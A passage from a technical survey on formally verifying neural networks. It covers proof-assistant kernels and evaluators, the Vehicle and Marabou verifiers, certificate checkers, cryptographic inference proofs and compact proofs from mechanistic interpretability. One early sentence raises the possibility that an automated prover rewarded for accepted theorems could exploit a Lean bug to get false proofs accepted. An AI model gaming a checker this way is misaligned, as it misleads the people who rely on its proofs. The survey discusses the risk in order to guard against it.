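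Kernel bugs remain a risk even without compiled code. The Lean bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture was in the kernel's treatment of nested data types, according to the postmortem that skybrian reposted. OSV's *CVE-2026-72703* describes a similar failure in Coq, where the kernel accepted a recursive function that never terminates, which allowed a proof of a contradiction. That proof used no axioms or unsafe settings, and `Print Assumptions` reported nothing. The bug first appeared in version 8.20, and the developers fixed it in 9.2.0.

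The opposing argument is that a large numerical program uses the evaluator in unusual ways. It creates definitions far longer than anything a person writes, fills arrays with millions of floats and performs billions of operations, some of them at the limits of a number format. Coq's bugs with float arrays, large blocks and wide multiplications were in code that few earlier proofs had used. Testing an evaluator on proofs in algebra shows little about how it behaves on a 100-megabyte table of weights.

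Assuming honest use is also less safe than it used to be. A person verifying a network has no reason to search for a string position that breaks Lean, but an automated prover rewarded for every accepted theorem might find one. For proofs from such a prover, a custom `extern` function deserves as much suspicion as an unproved axiom.

Some precautions take little effort. Isabelle can export the same program to OCaml, Haskell and Scala, so a user can run it with several compilers and compare the answers, though this wouldn't reveal a mistake in the translation steps that all three versions share. In Lean, `decide` can confirm the result on a small part of the network. Lean users have suggested a restricted `native_decide` that rejects unsafe replacements, so that only a real compiler bug could produce a contradiction.

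For single-input claims about small networks, the added risk from `eval` or `native_compute` is probably smaller than the risk that someone exported the wrong weights. The added risk matters more when the theorem will support a safety case and nobody can repeat the computation with a slower method.

### Evaluators with their own proofs

A third option is to prove the evaluator correct. The most complete example is Candle, a version of HOL Light written in the programming language CakeML. Its developers used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that the machine code of the whole prover accepts only valid theorems. In 2023 they added a kernel function called `compute` and extended the proof to cover it.

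A user gives Candle's `compute` function an expression and a list of equations that are already theorems. The function checks that the equations have a suitable form, evaluates the expression with an interpreter, and returns the theorem that the expression equals its value. This requires no oracle or extra axiom. The developers reported that some calculations ran several orders of magnitude faster than with the previous method, which applied one inference at a time.

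That comparison is with a very slow method, so it doesn't show that Candle can match Coq's native code. `compute` works on natural numbers and pairs, but not floats or arrays. An integer-only network would fit best, with each signed weight stored as a pair of a sign and a size.

CertiCoq is a compiler for Coq programs, written in Coq. It produces a restricted form of C, which CompCert then translates into machine code, so proofs cover most of the translation from Coq to machine code. The compiled code should run much faster than lazy conversion, but Coq's kernel doesn't run it. If a compiled program prints "true", the user must add that result as an axiom. The compiler's correctness proof justifies the axiom better than testing would, provided that the user ran the compiled program and copied its answer correctly.

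Verified extraction from Coq to OCaml has a shorter proof chain. Its developers proved the translation correct up to an intermediate language of the OCaml compiler, and the rest of that compiler remains trusted. They also showed that plain data results are safe to pass to unverified code, whereas passing functions can cause crashes. This restriction matters little for a network, since its input and output are plain data.

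Its speed should be close to that of ordinary extraction, because both use the same compiler in the last step. In the test of trivial recursive calls described earlier, ordinary extraction took 76% as long as `native_compute`. If the same ratio applied to the matrix benchmark, a multiply-accumulate with hardware floats would take about 0.08 microseconds instead of 0.10.

Researchers have built a two-stage compiler from Isabelle to CakeML. The first stage translates each set of equations and proves that translation correct. The second is a chain of compilers verified once for all programs. This removes the unverified code generator from the trusted computing base. However, `eval` doesn't use this compiler, so the lemmas about the compass network still depend on the unverified generator.

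## Taking an outside verifier's result as a postulate

Even a verified evaluator has to run the network. The alternative is to keep the network and its weights out of the proof assistant. A specialised program called a neural network verifier establishes a region claim about the trained network. The user then adds that claim to the proof assistant as a postulate and proves further theorems from it.

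This arrangement suits systems in which a network is only one component. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write such a system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the ordinary software around it and W is a model of the physical world. To prove a safety property Φ of the whole system, they look for a property ψ of the network alone and prove two statements:

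- ψ(N)
- for every function f, if ψ(f) holds, then Φ(W(S(f))) holds.

A verifier establishes ψ(N). The statement about every f contains no weights, so ordinary reasoning in a proof assistant is enough to prove it, and retraining the network does not invalidate it.

### A car in a crosswind

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool of the same name with the example of a car on a straight road whose edges are 3 units to either side of the centre line. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and a sensor measures its position across the road. At each step a controller c takes the current reading x and the previous reading y and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. The theorem is that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed never changes by more than 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

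The theorem covers any number of steps. Tools that automatically analyse a network together with its environment usually cover only a fixed number, rarely more than a few hundred.

Daggitt and colleagues proved the theorem by induction in Agda, a proof assistant in which, as in Coq, statements are types. The proof needs only one fact about the controller. Whenever x and y are both between −3.25 and 3.25,

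|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

This is ψ. To see why it is enough, suppose the car was at position p one step ago and is now at q. In the model, its next position is the sum of 2q − p, the controller's correction and the latest change in wind speed. The sensor errors are at most 0.25, so 2q − p differs from 2x − y by at most 0.75. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 units from the centre. The next reading is then within 3.25, so ψ applies again at the following step.

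The controller network had three dense layers and more than 20,000 nodes. Daggitt and colleagues admit that this size was "complete overkill" for the task. The formula y − 2x, which a single neuron with two weights can compute, satisfies ψ with the largest possible margin.

### From one specification to two queries

A Vehicle user writes ψ once, in a small functional language. The specification gives only the network's type, which here is two numbers in and one number out. The network stays in an ONNX file. Vehicle compiles the specification into a loss function for training, a set of queries for the verifier Marabou, and a module for a proof assistant.

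*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of the example in which the network takes readings scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its inputs are x₀ = (x + 4)/8 and x₁ = (y + 4)/8. The user still writes ψ in terms of the original readings in metres, and Vehicle converts it.

Marabou searches for numbers that satisfy a list of linear constraints, so Vehicle negates ψ and has Marabou search for a violation. If z is the network's output, the expression inside the absolute value becomes 16x₀ − 8x₁ + z − 4. It can be too low or too high, which gives two queries:

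- 16x₀ − 8x₁ + z ≤ 2.75
- −16x₀ + 8x₁ − z ≤ −5.25

In both queries, x₀ and x₁ must be between 0.09375 and 0.90625, the scaled values of −3.25 and 3.25. *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* (Daggitt, 2026) shows these constraints. If neither query has a solution, ψ holds. For the 20,000-node network, which took unscaled readings, Marabou settled both queries in about 20 seconds on a laptop.

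### What the proof assistant receives

The Agda module that Vehicle generates declares the controller as a postulate, a function with a type but no definition. It also states ψ as a theorem, with a macro that calls Vehicle in place of a proof. Agda users recheck their files several times a minute, so Vehicle doesn't rerun Marabou each time. It reads the result from a proof cache, which also stores the network file's location and a hash (a short fingerprint) of its contents. If the hash still matches and Marabou's result was positive, Agda accepts ψ. If someone has retrained the network, the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

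This link can fail undetected. In 2022, Vehicle could not detect when a user changed the statement in the generated Agda file, for example by replacing 1.25 with 0.25. *Exporting a specification to an ITP*, in Vehicle's manual, warns that Agda reruns the macro only when it first checks the module or when the module changes. A user who retrains the network during a session may therefore see no error.

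Vehicle now also exports to Coq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and Daggitt and colleagues proved the car theorem in all four systems. It does not yet export to Lean. According to Daggitt, adding support for a proof assistant takes about 800 lines of Haskell and 200 lines in the proof assistant's own language.

| Proof assistant | How the property ψ appears | Link to the proof cache |
|---|---|---|
| Agda | Theorem that relies on the cached result, or a postulate if the user exports without a cache | Yes |
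| Coq | Postulate by default, or a lemma that relies on the cached result | Yes, if the user supplies a cache |
| Isabelle/HOL | Assumption of a locale, a named context for theorems | No |
| Imandra | Postulate | No |

Isabelle's version adds no postulate to the logic. A theorem proved inside the locale amounts to "for every controller that satisfies ψ, the car stays on the road". Someone still has to make sure that the real controller satisfies ψ.

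In Coq, Daggitt and colleagues also verified a simulated medical device that gives the antibiotic vancomycin at regular intervals. A network chooses each dose from five measurements, including the current drug concentration. ψ requires that this concentration plus the peak from the new dose stays within a safe limit. If doses are far enough apart, the drug left over from earlier doses only declines after the new dose, so the total never exceeds the limit. The Coq proof is about 1,200 lines long and uses libraries for derivatives and exponentials.

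The dosing network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons and 9,089 parameters in total. At the earlier estimate of 0.3 microseconds per multiply-accumulate, Coq could run it for one patient in about 3 milliseconds. But ψ covers every patient within stated ranges, so they used Marabou to verify it.

### What has to be trusted

The car theorem depends on Marabou, any solver that Marabou calls, and Vehicle's translations. Daggitt and colleagues gave the Vehicle language a formal semantics and proved in Agda that compiling to queries and loss functions preserves its meaning, but they had no such proof for the export to proof assistants. The 2026 paper adds a short pen-and-paper argument for one stage of the export, assuming that Vehicle's type checker works correctly. Daggitt and colleagues consider a mismatch unlikely because the language is so small.

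A translation error could make a verifier approve any network, as a misprint in the 2022 paper shows. The paper's intermediate queries reverse the bounds on the readings, as in 3.25 ≤ p₀ ≤ −3.25. No number satisfies these bounds, so a verifier would find no violation. The final queries in the paper have the bounds in the correct order.

Another risk is that Vehicle or Marabou misreads the ONNX file containing the network. In 2022, Daggitt and colleagues had to add an ONNX reader to Marabou themselves, using undocumented parts of the ONNX software. If a reader misinterpreted an operation, Marabou would verify a different network, and the hash would still match because the file would be unchanged.

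Finally, people have to read the specification correctly. The car's software must scale its readings exactly as the specification does, and the wind and sensor limits must hold on the real road. Vehicle also treats the network as a function on real numbers, so the proof does not account for rounding in the deployed network.

### How one false postulate spreads

On the square 2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 4, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2, the outputs of the small network N from the beginning range from 5 to 11. Suppose a faulty verifier reports that N never exceeds 10 there, and a user adds this as a postulate. If N has a definition in the proof assistant, the kernel can compute N(4, 0) = 11. Together with the postulate, this gives 11 ≤ 10, a contradiction from which the user could prove any statement, including that the car stays on the road and that it doesn't.

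With Vehicle this contradiction can't arise, because the network has no definition in Agda and its output can't be computed there. But that makes the error harder to notice. Suppose Marabou missed one counterexample, the readings x = 2 and y = 1, for which the real network returns 0 but ψ requires a value between −4.25 and −1.75. If the car has just moved from position 1 to position 2 and the wind speed rises by 1, its next position is 2·2 − 1 + 0 + 1 = 4, which is one unit off the road. Agda still accepts the theorem that the car never leaves the road, because the proof is valid for any controller that satisfies ψ. This car's controller doesn't satisfy ψ, so the theorem guarantees nothing about this car, and neither does any later theorem that uses it, such as one about avoiding other traffic.

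### Documented errors in verifiers

Such an error occurred in a 2023 competition, when the Marabou team reported success on every instance of a vision transformer benchmark. No participant found a counterexample, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests for such errors. It uses 26 small networks trained to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting standard searches for mistakes, which left 206 hidden counterexamples. A verifier that reports the region around one of them as safe must be wrong. The table gives the number of false "safe" results, calculated from the paper's percentages. Where there are two numbers, they are for two search strategies.

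| Verifier | Average pooling (20 counterexamples) | Tanh activation (18) | Vision transformers (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 and 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 10 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 | Not supported |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | Not supported |

No verifier gave a false result on the other 148 counterexamples. Of these, 137 were in ReLU networks with only fully connected and convolutional layers, a class that includes the dosing network. However, the verifiers reached no conclusion on most of those 137 within the 100-second limit, so the test provides little evidence about how reliable their positive results are.

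The errors on average pooling came from the library auto_LiRPA. Average pooling replaces each block of pixels with its mean, and the library computed bounds as if each block started where the previous one ended. When that was false, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use this library, so a user who compared them could have seen both give the same wrong answer. The library's developers have fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi, an outside optimisation program, but the exact cause is unknown.

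The annual competition has since adopted a version of this test in which every instance has a counterexample, so a report that none exists probably indicates a bug (*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

### Is the postulate worth its risk?

The main argument for the postulate is that it allows proofs about much larger networks. When Daggitt and colleagues verified their 20,000-node controller, recent Coq formalisations had handled networks of 10 or 20 nodes. Two years later, they reported that the largest network verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons, while specialised verifiers could handle up to millions. The Agda proof about the car would not get longer if the network were a thousand times larger. The verifier does take longer on larger networks, though, and can need hours or days.

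Another advantage is that the assumption is explicit, like Lean's axiom for a compiled computation, so anyone who doubts it can test it separately. Vehicle can now write its queries in VNN-LIB, a standard format that more than a dozen verifiers support, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). Agreement between two verifiers is useful evidence if they don't share the library that computes their bounds.

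Still, the postulate requires more trust than compiled evaluation does. An evaluator repeats ordinary arithmetic on one input, whereas a verifier has to rule out violations among infinitely many inputs, using intricate code optimised for speed. For a car or a medical device, the documented errors are a good reason not to rely on a single verifier's answer. A stronger remedy is to replace the postulate with a proof that the proof assistant can check. Isabelle's locales already allow this. If someone defines the network and proves that it satisfies ψ, every theorem in the locale becomes a theorem about that network.

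## Certificates and verified checkers for network properties

A proof assistant kernel would be far too slow to repeat a verifier's search, but the verifier can record what it found in a certificate. A much simpler program can then use the certificate to confirm the claimed network property without searching. If someone has proved that this program accepts only true claims, it is a verified checker, and nobody has to trust the verifier.

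### Intervals and linear bounds

Some region claims need hardly any search. Take the small network

N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and let x₁ be between 2.9 and 3.1 and x₂ between 0.9 and 1.1. Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits that each neuron's value cannot leave. With intervals, the first hidden value is between 1.8 and 2.2 and the second between 5.7 and 6.3, so the output is between 7.5 and 8.5. The true range is 7.7 to 8.3. Intervals are too wide because the lower limit of 7.5 assumes that x₂ is 1.1 in one neuron and 0.9 in the other.

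Linear bounds avoid this by keeping the formulas and substituting the input limits only at the end. Both neurons are active on this region, so the output is (x₁ − x₂) + (2x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 3x₁ − 1. The x₂ terms cancel, and the limits on x₁ give an exact output range of 7.7 to 8.3.

A neuron that is active for some inputs and inactive for others needs an approximation. On the larger region 1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2, the first neuron's input t = x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 3. There, ReLU lies between two straight lines:

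αt ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ ¾(t + 1).

The lower line is valid for any α from 0 to 1. The second neuron is still always active. With α = 1, the output is at least 3x₁ − 1 ≥ 2 and at most 2.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ − 0.25 ≤ 8.5. The true range is 2 to 8, and interval arithmetic gives 1 to 10.

This method is known as CROWN, and a certificate can contain, for example, its α values. Finding the best α for thousands of neurons takes a search, but the checker only has to test that each α is between 0 and 1 and recalculate the bounds, because any α in that range gives a valid bound, even if a poor choice makes it looser.

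Linear bounds take more computation than intervals, because each output becomes a formula in all the inputs. For the digit classifier with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, this takes about a million multiply-accumulates for the upper bounds and another million for the lower ones. At the earlier estimate of 0.3 microseconds each, Coq's bytecode machine would need about 0.6 seconds, plus some time to account for rounding.

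### A tree of cases

On the larger region the output is always below 8.2, but the linear bounds above only prove that it is below 8.5. An exact proof has to treat the two cases of the first neuron separately. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended the verifier Marabou to record such proofs.

Suppose that some input gives an output y of at least 8.2. Let b be the first neuron's value before ReLU and f its value afterwards. Then two equations hold:

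- x₁ − x₂ − b = 0
- f + 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 − y = 0

If the neuron is inactive, f is 0. The left side of the second equation is then at most 0 + 6 + 2 − 1 − 8.2 = −1.2, so it cannot be 0. If the neuron is active, there is a third equation, b − f = 0. Adding all three gives 3x₁ − 1 − y = 0, but the left side is at most 9 − 1 − 8.2 = −0.2. Both cases are impossible, so no such input exists.

The certificate for this proof is a tree with one split and two leaves. Each leaf contains one multiplier per equation, (0, 1) for the inactive case and (1, 1, 1) for the active one. The checker confirms that the branches are the two cases of a ReLU, adds up the multiplied equations and substitutes the limits. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints like these have no solution, and Marabou can construct them while it runs. The certificate also contains lemmas, such as the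 fact that the second neuron is always active, along with the multipliers that prove them.

### Proof sizes and failed leaves

Isac and colleagues tested this on the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Marabou proved 113 properties, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per property. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average. Checking them took 66.5% less time than solving.

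The check failed at 77 leaves, spread over 16 properties, probably because of rounding errors in Marabou. cvc5, a general solver less prone to such errors, confirmed each of these leaves in under 20 seconds. Marabou's answers were therefore right even though some of its multipliers were wrong.

Their paper measures proof size in leaves, which can be roughly converted to bytes. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons and five outputs, so each leaf needs at least 305 multipliers. At eight bytes per multiplier, 13,000 leaves take about 30 megabytes, not counting lemmas.

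Lemmas probably take up more space than the leaves. Marabou stores every lemma as it learns it, including those the final proof doesn't need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods that trace which lemmas each leaf's contradiction depends on and delete the rest. The best method also looks for unnecessary dependencies. Across several benchmarks, it shrank proofs by 37% to 82% on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

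None of this guarantees short proofs. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A method that always produced short certificates would prove that NP equals coNP, which most researchers expect to be false.

The certificates also don't cover all of Marabou's work. In the 2022 tests, Marabou simplified each problem before it began recording, so a mistake in that step would go unnoticed. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), proof production works with only some of the verifier's features.

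### Checking Marabou's proofs in Imandra

Marabou's checker is a C++ program that calculates with rounded numbers, so it could accept a wrong proof. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote it in the theorem prover Imandra with exact arithmetic. They ran the new checker as compiled OCaml code on five ACAS Xu proofs. It took 311 to 2,210 seconds per proof, 121 to 180 times as long as the C++ checker, which took 2.6 to 15.1 seconds.

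Checking lemmas took about four fifths of that time. The checker has a faster mode that accepts lemmas unchecked, but a proof that passes in this mode could rest on a false lemma.

Imarabou, a later version described by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, was even slower relative to the C++ checker. On 90 properties of a network that steers a small robot, the C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds on average and Imarabou about 106 seconds, some 2,100 times as long. Marabou took only about 0.92 seconds to solve the problems and write the proofs. The researchers attribute much of the slowdown to data structures they chose because these were easy to reason about.

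Imarabou's developers proved in Imandra that the multipliers at a leaf of the proof tree rule out a solution, that the two cases of a ReLU cover every possibility, and that all eight of Marabou's lemma rules are valid. They had not yet combined these results into a theorem that the claim is true whenever Imarabou accepts the whole tree. Imarabou therefore has a verified core, but some of its code still has to be trusted.

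A checker inside Coq's kernel might be faster than this. Combining the equations at a leaf uses each weight about once, so it takes roughly as much computation as running the network, or 13,000 multiply-accumulates. For 13,000 leaves, the total is about 170 million multiply-accumulates, which Coq's bytecode machine could do in about 50 seconds with hardware floats. If lemmas again took four fifths of the time, an average ACAS Xu proof would take about four minutes. The checker would also have to allow for rounding, which would take more time.

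### Checking bounds in Lean

TorchLean, the Lean framework described earlier, accepts certificates from α,β-CROWN, an external verifier that uses linear bounds. Each certificate contains an interval for each neuron's input, linear bounds for each operation, the values of α and, if needed, a list of neurons assumed to be active or inactive. The Lean checker recalculates each step and rejects the certificate if any bound fails the check.

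The competition times that George and colleagues published don't measure how much time verification adds, because Lean and the external solver computed different bounds. The Lean code also ran outside the kernel.

The interval method in LeanCert's *Verified Neural Network Propagation* could run in the kernel, but the documentation gives no running times. The soundness theorems for one and two layers would cover the digit classifier if its last layer ended in a ReLU. On the small square around (3, 1), LeanCert would compute output bounds of 7.5 and 8.5, or slightly wider ones if it rounds, so it could prove that N is above 7 but not above 7.6.

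### A robustness certifier in Dafny

The certifier in Tobler, Syeda and Murray's *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) does most of its computation once per network instead of once per region. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic program verifier. For each pair of classes, it computes a number L such that moving the input by a distance ε changes the difference between the two classes' scores by at most εL. For example, if L is 8 and the winning score leads by 3, moving the input by up to 0.3 cannot change the answer, because the lead shrinks by at most 0.3 · 8 = 2.4. Checking each answer this way takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network.

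Computing L takes much longer. The certifier repeatedly replaces each layer's weight matrix M with MᵀM to find an upper bound on how much the layer can stretch a vector. It calculates with exact fractions, truncates them to 16 decimal places and tracks the error. On a laptop, this took 17 minutes for a digit classifier with eight hidden layers and about 216,000 weights, 20 minutes for a classifier of clothing images with about 400,000 weights, and 19 hours for a classifier of small colour photographs with about 1.8 million weights.

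Most of those 19 hours probably went into the first layer. It has 3,072 inputs and 512 outputs, so MᵀM is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, and the whole calculation takes roughly 160 billion multiply-accumulates. That is about 0.4 microseconds each, and the digit classifier's time gives nearly the same figure. A matrix and its transpose have the same maximum stretch factor, so the certifier could start from Mᵀ instead and work with a 512 × 512 matrix. By the same estimate, this would take about ten minutes, although someone would have to prove or assume one more fact about matrices.

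The verified limits are almost as tight as unverified ones. With ε = 0.3, the certifier approved 95.74% of 10,000 digit images, against 95.76% for an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues. The earlier certifier also had bugs. When Tobler and colleagues rescaled a network's weights in a way that barely affected its true robustness, it reported that 98.42% of the images were classified correctly and robustly at ε = 1.58. They found changes within that distance that altered the network's answer for 8,682 of those images.

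Dafny has no small kernel, so users have to trust its verifier and compiler. Tobler and colleagues also assume three mathematical facts without proof, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Their certifier handles only ReLU networks without biases, and its theorem is about exact arithmetic.

Coq's kernel could check the same kind of limit with the matrix tactic described earlier. A layer stretches no vector by a factor of c or more if c²I − MMᵀ is positive definite, where I is the identity matrix. An untrusted program could supply c. For the layer with 3,072 inputs, computing MMᵀ would take about two minutes in bytecode and the decomposition about seven seconds, plus some time to bound the rounding errors.

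The table compares the checkers. None of the published times comes from a proof assistant's kernel.

| Checker | Networks | Checking time | Compared with an unverified checker | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desmartin and colleagues, 2023 version | ACAS Xu, about 13,000 parameters | 5 to 37 minutes per proof | 121 to 180 times as long | Compiled OCaml code |
| Desmartin and colleagues, 2024 version | Robot navigation | 106 seconds on average | About 2,100 times as long | Code written in Imandra |
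| George and colleagues, linear bounds | Fully connected digit classifiers | 14.21 seconds for 30 properties | No comparison of the same method | Lean program outside the kernel |
| LeanCert, intervals | Up to two layers | Not published | Not published | Could run in Lean's kernel |
| Tobler and colleagues | About 216,000 to 1.8 million weights | 17 minutes to 19 hours once, then 8 milliseconds per answer | Not published | Compiled Dafny code |

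### Freivalds' test

Verifying a claim about a single input takes only arithmetic, with no search, so a certificate can help only if checking the arithmetic is easier than doing it. This is the case for multiplying two matrices. To check that WX = Y, Freivalds' test picks a random vector r and compares W(Xr) with Yr, which takes three matrix-vector products instead of a product of two matrices.

If Y is wrong, WX − Y has a nonzero entry. Once the other entries of r are fixed, at most one value of the entry that multiplies it makes that row's product with r zero. If each entry of r is drawn at random from a million values, the test therefore misses the error with probability at most one in a million.

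Suppose X contains 60,000 digit images and W is the digit classifier's first layer. Computing WX takes 6 billion multiply-accumulates, or about 30 minutes in Coq's bytecode machine. If the certificate supplies the 7.7 million hidden values, the test takes about 55 million multiply-accumulates, or 16 seconds. The arithmetic has to be exact, because rounding would make an otherwise correct product fail the test.

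With a single image, X is one column and r is a single number, so the test has to compute the whole product. Multiplying W on the left by a random vector doesn't help, because that product alone takes as many steps as running the layer. The product could be reused for many images, but only if whoever supplies the answers doesn't know the random vector.

Passing the test doesn't prove the theorem WX = Y. The kernel can prove that any given wrong Y passes for at most one in a million choices of r, and it can confirm that Y passes for a particular r. But some wrong Y also passes for that r, and the logic cannot express that somebody chose r fairly.

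For whole numbers, choosing r as (1, B, B², …) removes the uncertainty if B is larger than any possible error in an entry of Y. The errors then behave like the digits of a number in base B, which is zero only if every digit is zero. If the check passes, the kernel can conclude that WX = Y. But the entries of r would have up to about 1.5 million bits for 60,000 images and 8-bit weights and pixels. The kernel would perform fewer operations, but each would take much longer.

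### Cryptographic proofs of inference

In cryptographic proof of inference, whoever runs the network also produces a short proof that the output is correct. They first publish a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties them to particular weights. They express the calculation as polynomial equations over whole numbers modulo a large prime, and the checker tests them at random points. As in Freivalds' test, a false equation is very unlikely to hold at a random point. A hash function usually supplies the random points, so anyone can check the proof later.

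These proofs cover far larger networks than any of the checkers above. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving an inference by a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Like most such systems, zkLLM uses an integer version of the network, so the proof doesn't cover the rounding in a floating-point model.

A proof assistant could run the checker and even verify its code, but it couldn't prove that every accepted proof is right, because the checker would accept some proofs of false statements. The system is secure only because finding such a proof would require something believed to be infeasible, such as computing certain discrete logarithms. Adding a postulate that every accepted proof is right would be dangerous, since a user might prove that a counterexample exists, without finding it, and derive a contradiction.

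It would be safer to postulate only the single result that the network with this commitment gives this output on this input. This postulate resembles the axiom Lean adds for each compiled computation, but it depends on a cryptographic assumption as well as on software. It also doesn't have to list billions of weights. To support a region claim, the proof could cover a run of a bound checker instead of the network, but producing it would take longer because the checker does more arithmetic.

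## Proofs that use a network's structure to compute less

The checkers described so far work for any network of a supported type and don't require knowledge of how it reaches its answers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) investigates how much such knowledge can shorten a proof. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the algorithms that trained networks have learned.

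Their theorems are about accuracy over all possible inputs. If the number of inputs is finite, one can always prove such a theorem by running the network on every input. Running it on only half of them can't prove a lower bound above 50%, because the network might be wrong on all the others. Without any understanding of the network, the guaranteed accuracy therefore grows only in proportion to the number of inputs checked.

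### What counts as the length of a proof

Each of the small-transformer proofs mentioned earlier consists of a program C, which computes an accuracy bound from the weights, and a general argument Q that the bound is valid. Q is short, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the operations C performs. They don't count the time people spend studying the network. Counting symbols would be misleading in Coq or Lean, where `refl` can stand for hours of computation. Gross told Filan that checking time is the right measure in such systems.

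No proof assistant has checked either part. Gross and colleagues prove only Q in the paper, by hand, and include no record of C's runs in PyTorch. A reader can therefore check that C's method is valid but has to rerun the published code to confirm the bounds for particular models. C uses floating-point numbers, so a complete proof also needs an argument about rounding.

### How the models find the largest number

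The task is to output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, which gives 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers on this task from different random starting points. Each has one layer, one attention head, vectors of length 32 and 8,320 parameters. Their average accuracy is 99.92%.

A model's score for each possible answer has two parts. The first comes from a weighted average of lists of 64 scores, one list for each number in the sequence. The weights, called attention, come from a softmax. The second part, the direct path, depends only on the last number.

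In the trained models, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one. The scores it contributes favour the number itself by about 22 points on average. The models therefore attend mostly to the largest number and copy it. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of sequences.

With these average figures, the 20 in the sequence (5, 20, 18, 3) gets about 92% of the attention and outscores the 18 by about 18 points. In (19, 20, 19, 19), it gets 53% and leads by about 1.5 points. Scores from the direct path are typically around 2.5, which could reverse such a small lead, so a proof has to deal with these close cases.

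### From every sequence to three numbers

Let v be the number of possible tokens (here 64), k the length of the sequence and d the length of the vectors. Running the model on every sequence has a cost that grows like

vᵏ⁺¹·k·d,

which is exponential in k.

The proof that needs less computation uses the fact that a weighted average can't be more extreme than its most extreme member. In sequences with a given largest number and a given last number, the other numbers shift the average towards wrong answers. A sequence that mixes several of these numbers does no worse than one that repeats the most harmful one. The proof therefore only has to check "pure" sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For (5, 20, 18, 3), these include (5, 20, 5, 3) and (18, 20, 18, 3). If the model is right on all the pure sequences that can be built from those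 four numbers, it is right on the original.

The simplest version of the proof would leave open the possibility that the model pays no attention to the largest number, so it would guarantee only 0% accuracy. Gross and colleagues therefore track how softmax makes attention depend on the numbers in the sequence.

Position has little effect in these models, so the proof assumes the worst order for each combination. This leaves at most about v³k cases of about k steps each, where v is the vocabulary size and k is the sequence length. The total computation therefore grows like v³k² instead of exponentially with the sequence length. Gross told Filan that this step requires only one insight, that the model gets the right answer by attending to a single token. The proof treats everything else the model does as error.

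For K = 4, the cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and guarantees an accuracy of 95.31% on average. The savings grow quickly with K. On further models, the same method guaranteed 94.1% for K = 5, 91.4% for K = 10 and 88.4% for K = 20, in under two minutes. Brute force for K = 20 would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. Gross's comparison with GPT-4's training in the interview was therefore far too low.

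### Cheaper proofs with weaker bounds

The cubic proof still goes through combinations of three numbers. Gross and colleagues also constructed 100 strategies that don't, for a total of 102 including brute force and the cubic proof.

These strategies save work by taking the worst case for each part of the model separately, which can give a loose bound. For example, suppose a score is the sum of f and g, which both depend on a choice y. For y = 1, f is 0 and g is 10 or 11. For y = 2, f is 10 and g is 0 or 1. The sum is always at least 10, but adding the separate minimums gives a lower bound of 0, because it combines f at y = 1 with g at y = 2.

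The "mean+diff trick" repairs this by moving the average of g for each y, here 10.5 or 0.5, from g to f. The minimum of f plus this average is 10.5, and what remains of g is at least −0.5, so the bound is 10 again. In the real models, the trick raised the guaranteed accuracy of the basic sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2%.

The table lists some of the strategies for K = 4, with accuracies averaged over the 151 models. The last column is a rough estimate of running time on Coq's bytecode machine, assuming 0.3 microseconds per multiply-accumulate and counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations. It leaves out the time for exponentials and rounding.

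| Strategy | Cost grows like | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Estimated time in Coq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 8 months |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 5 s |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 0.3 s |
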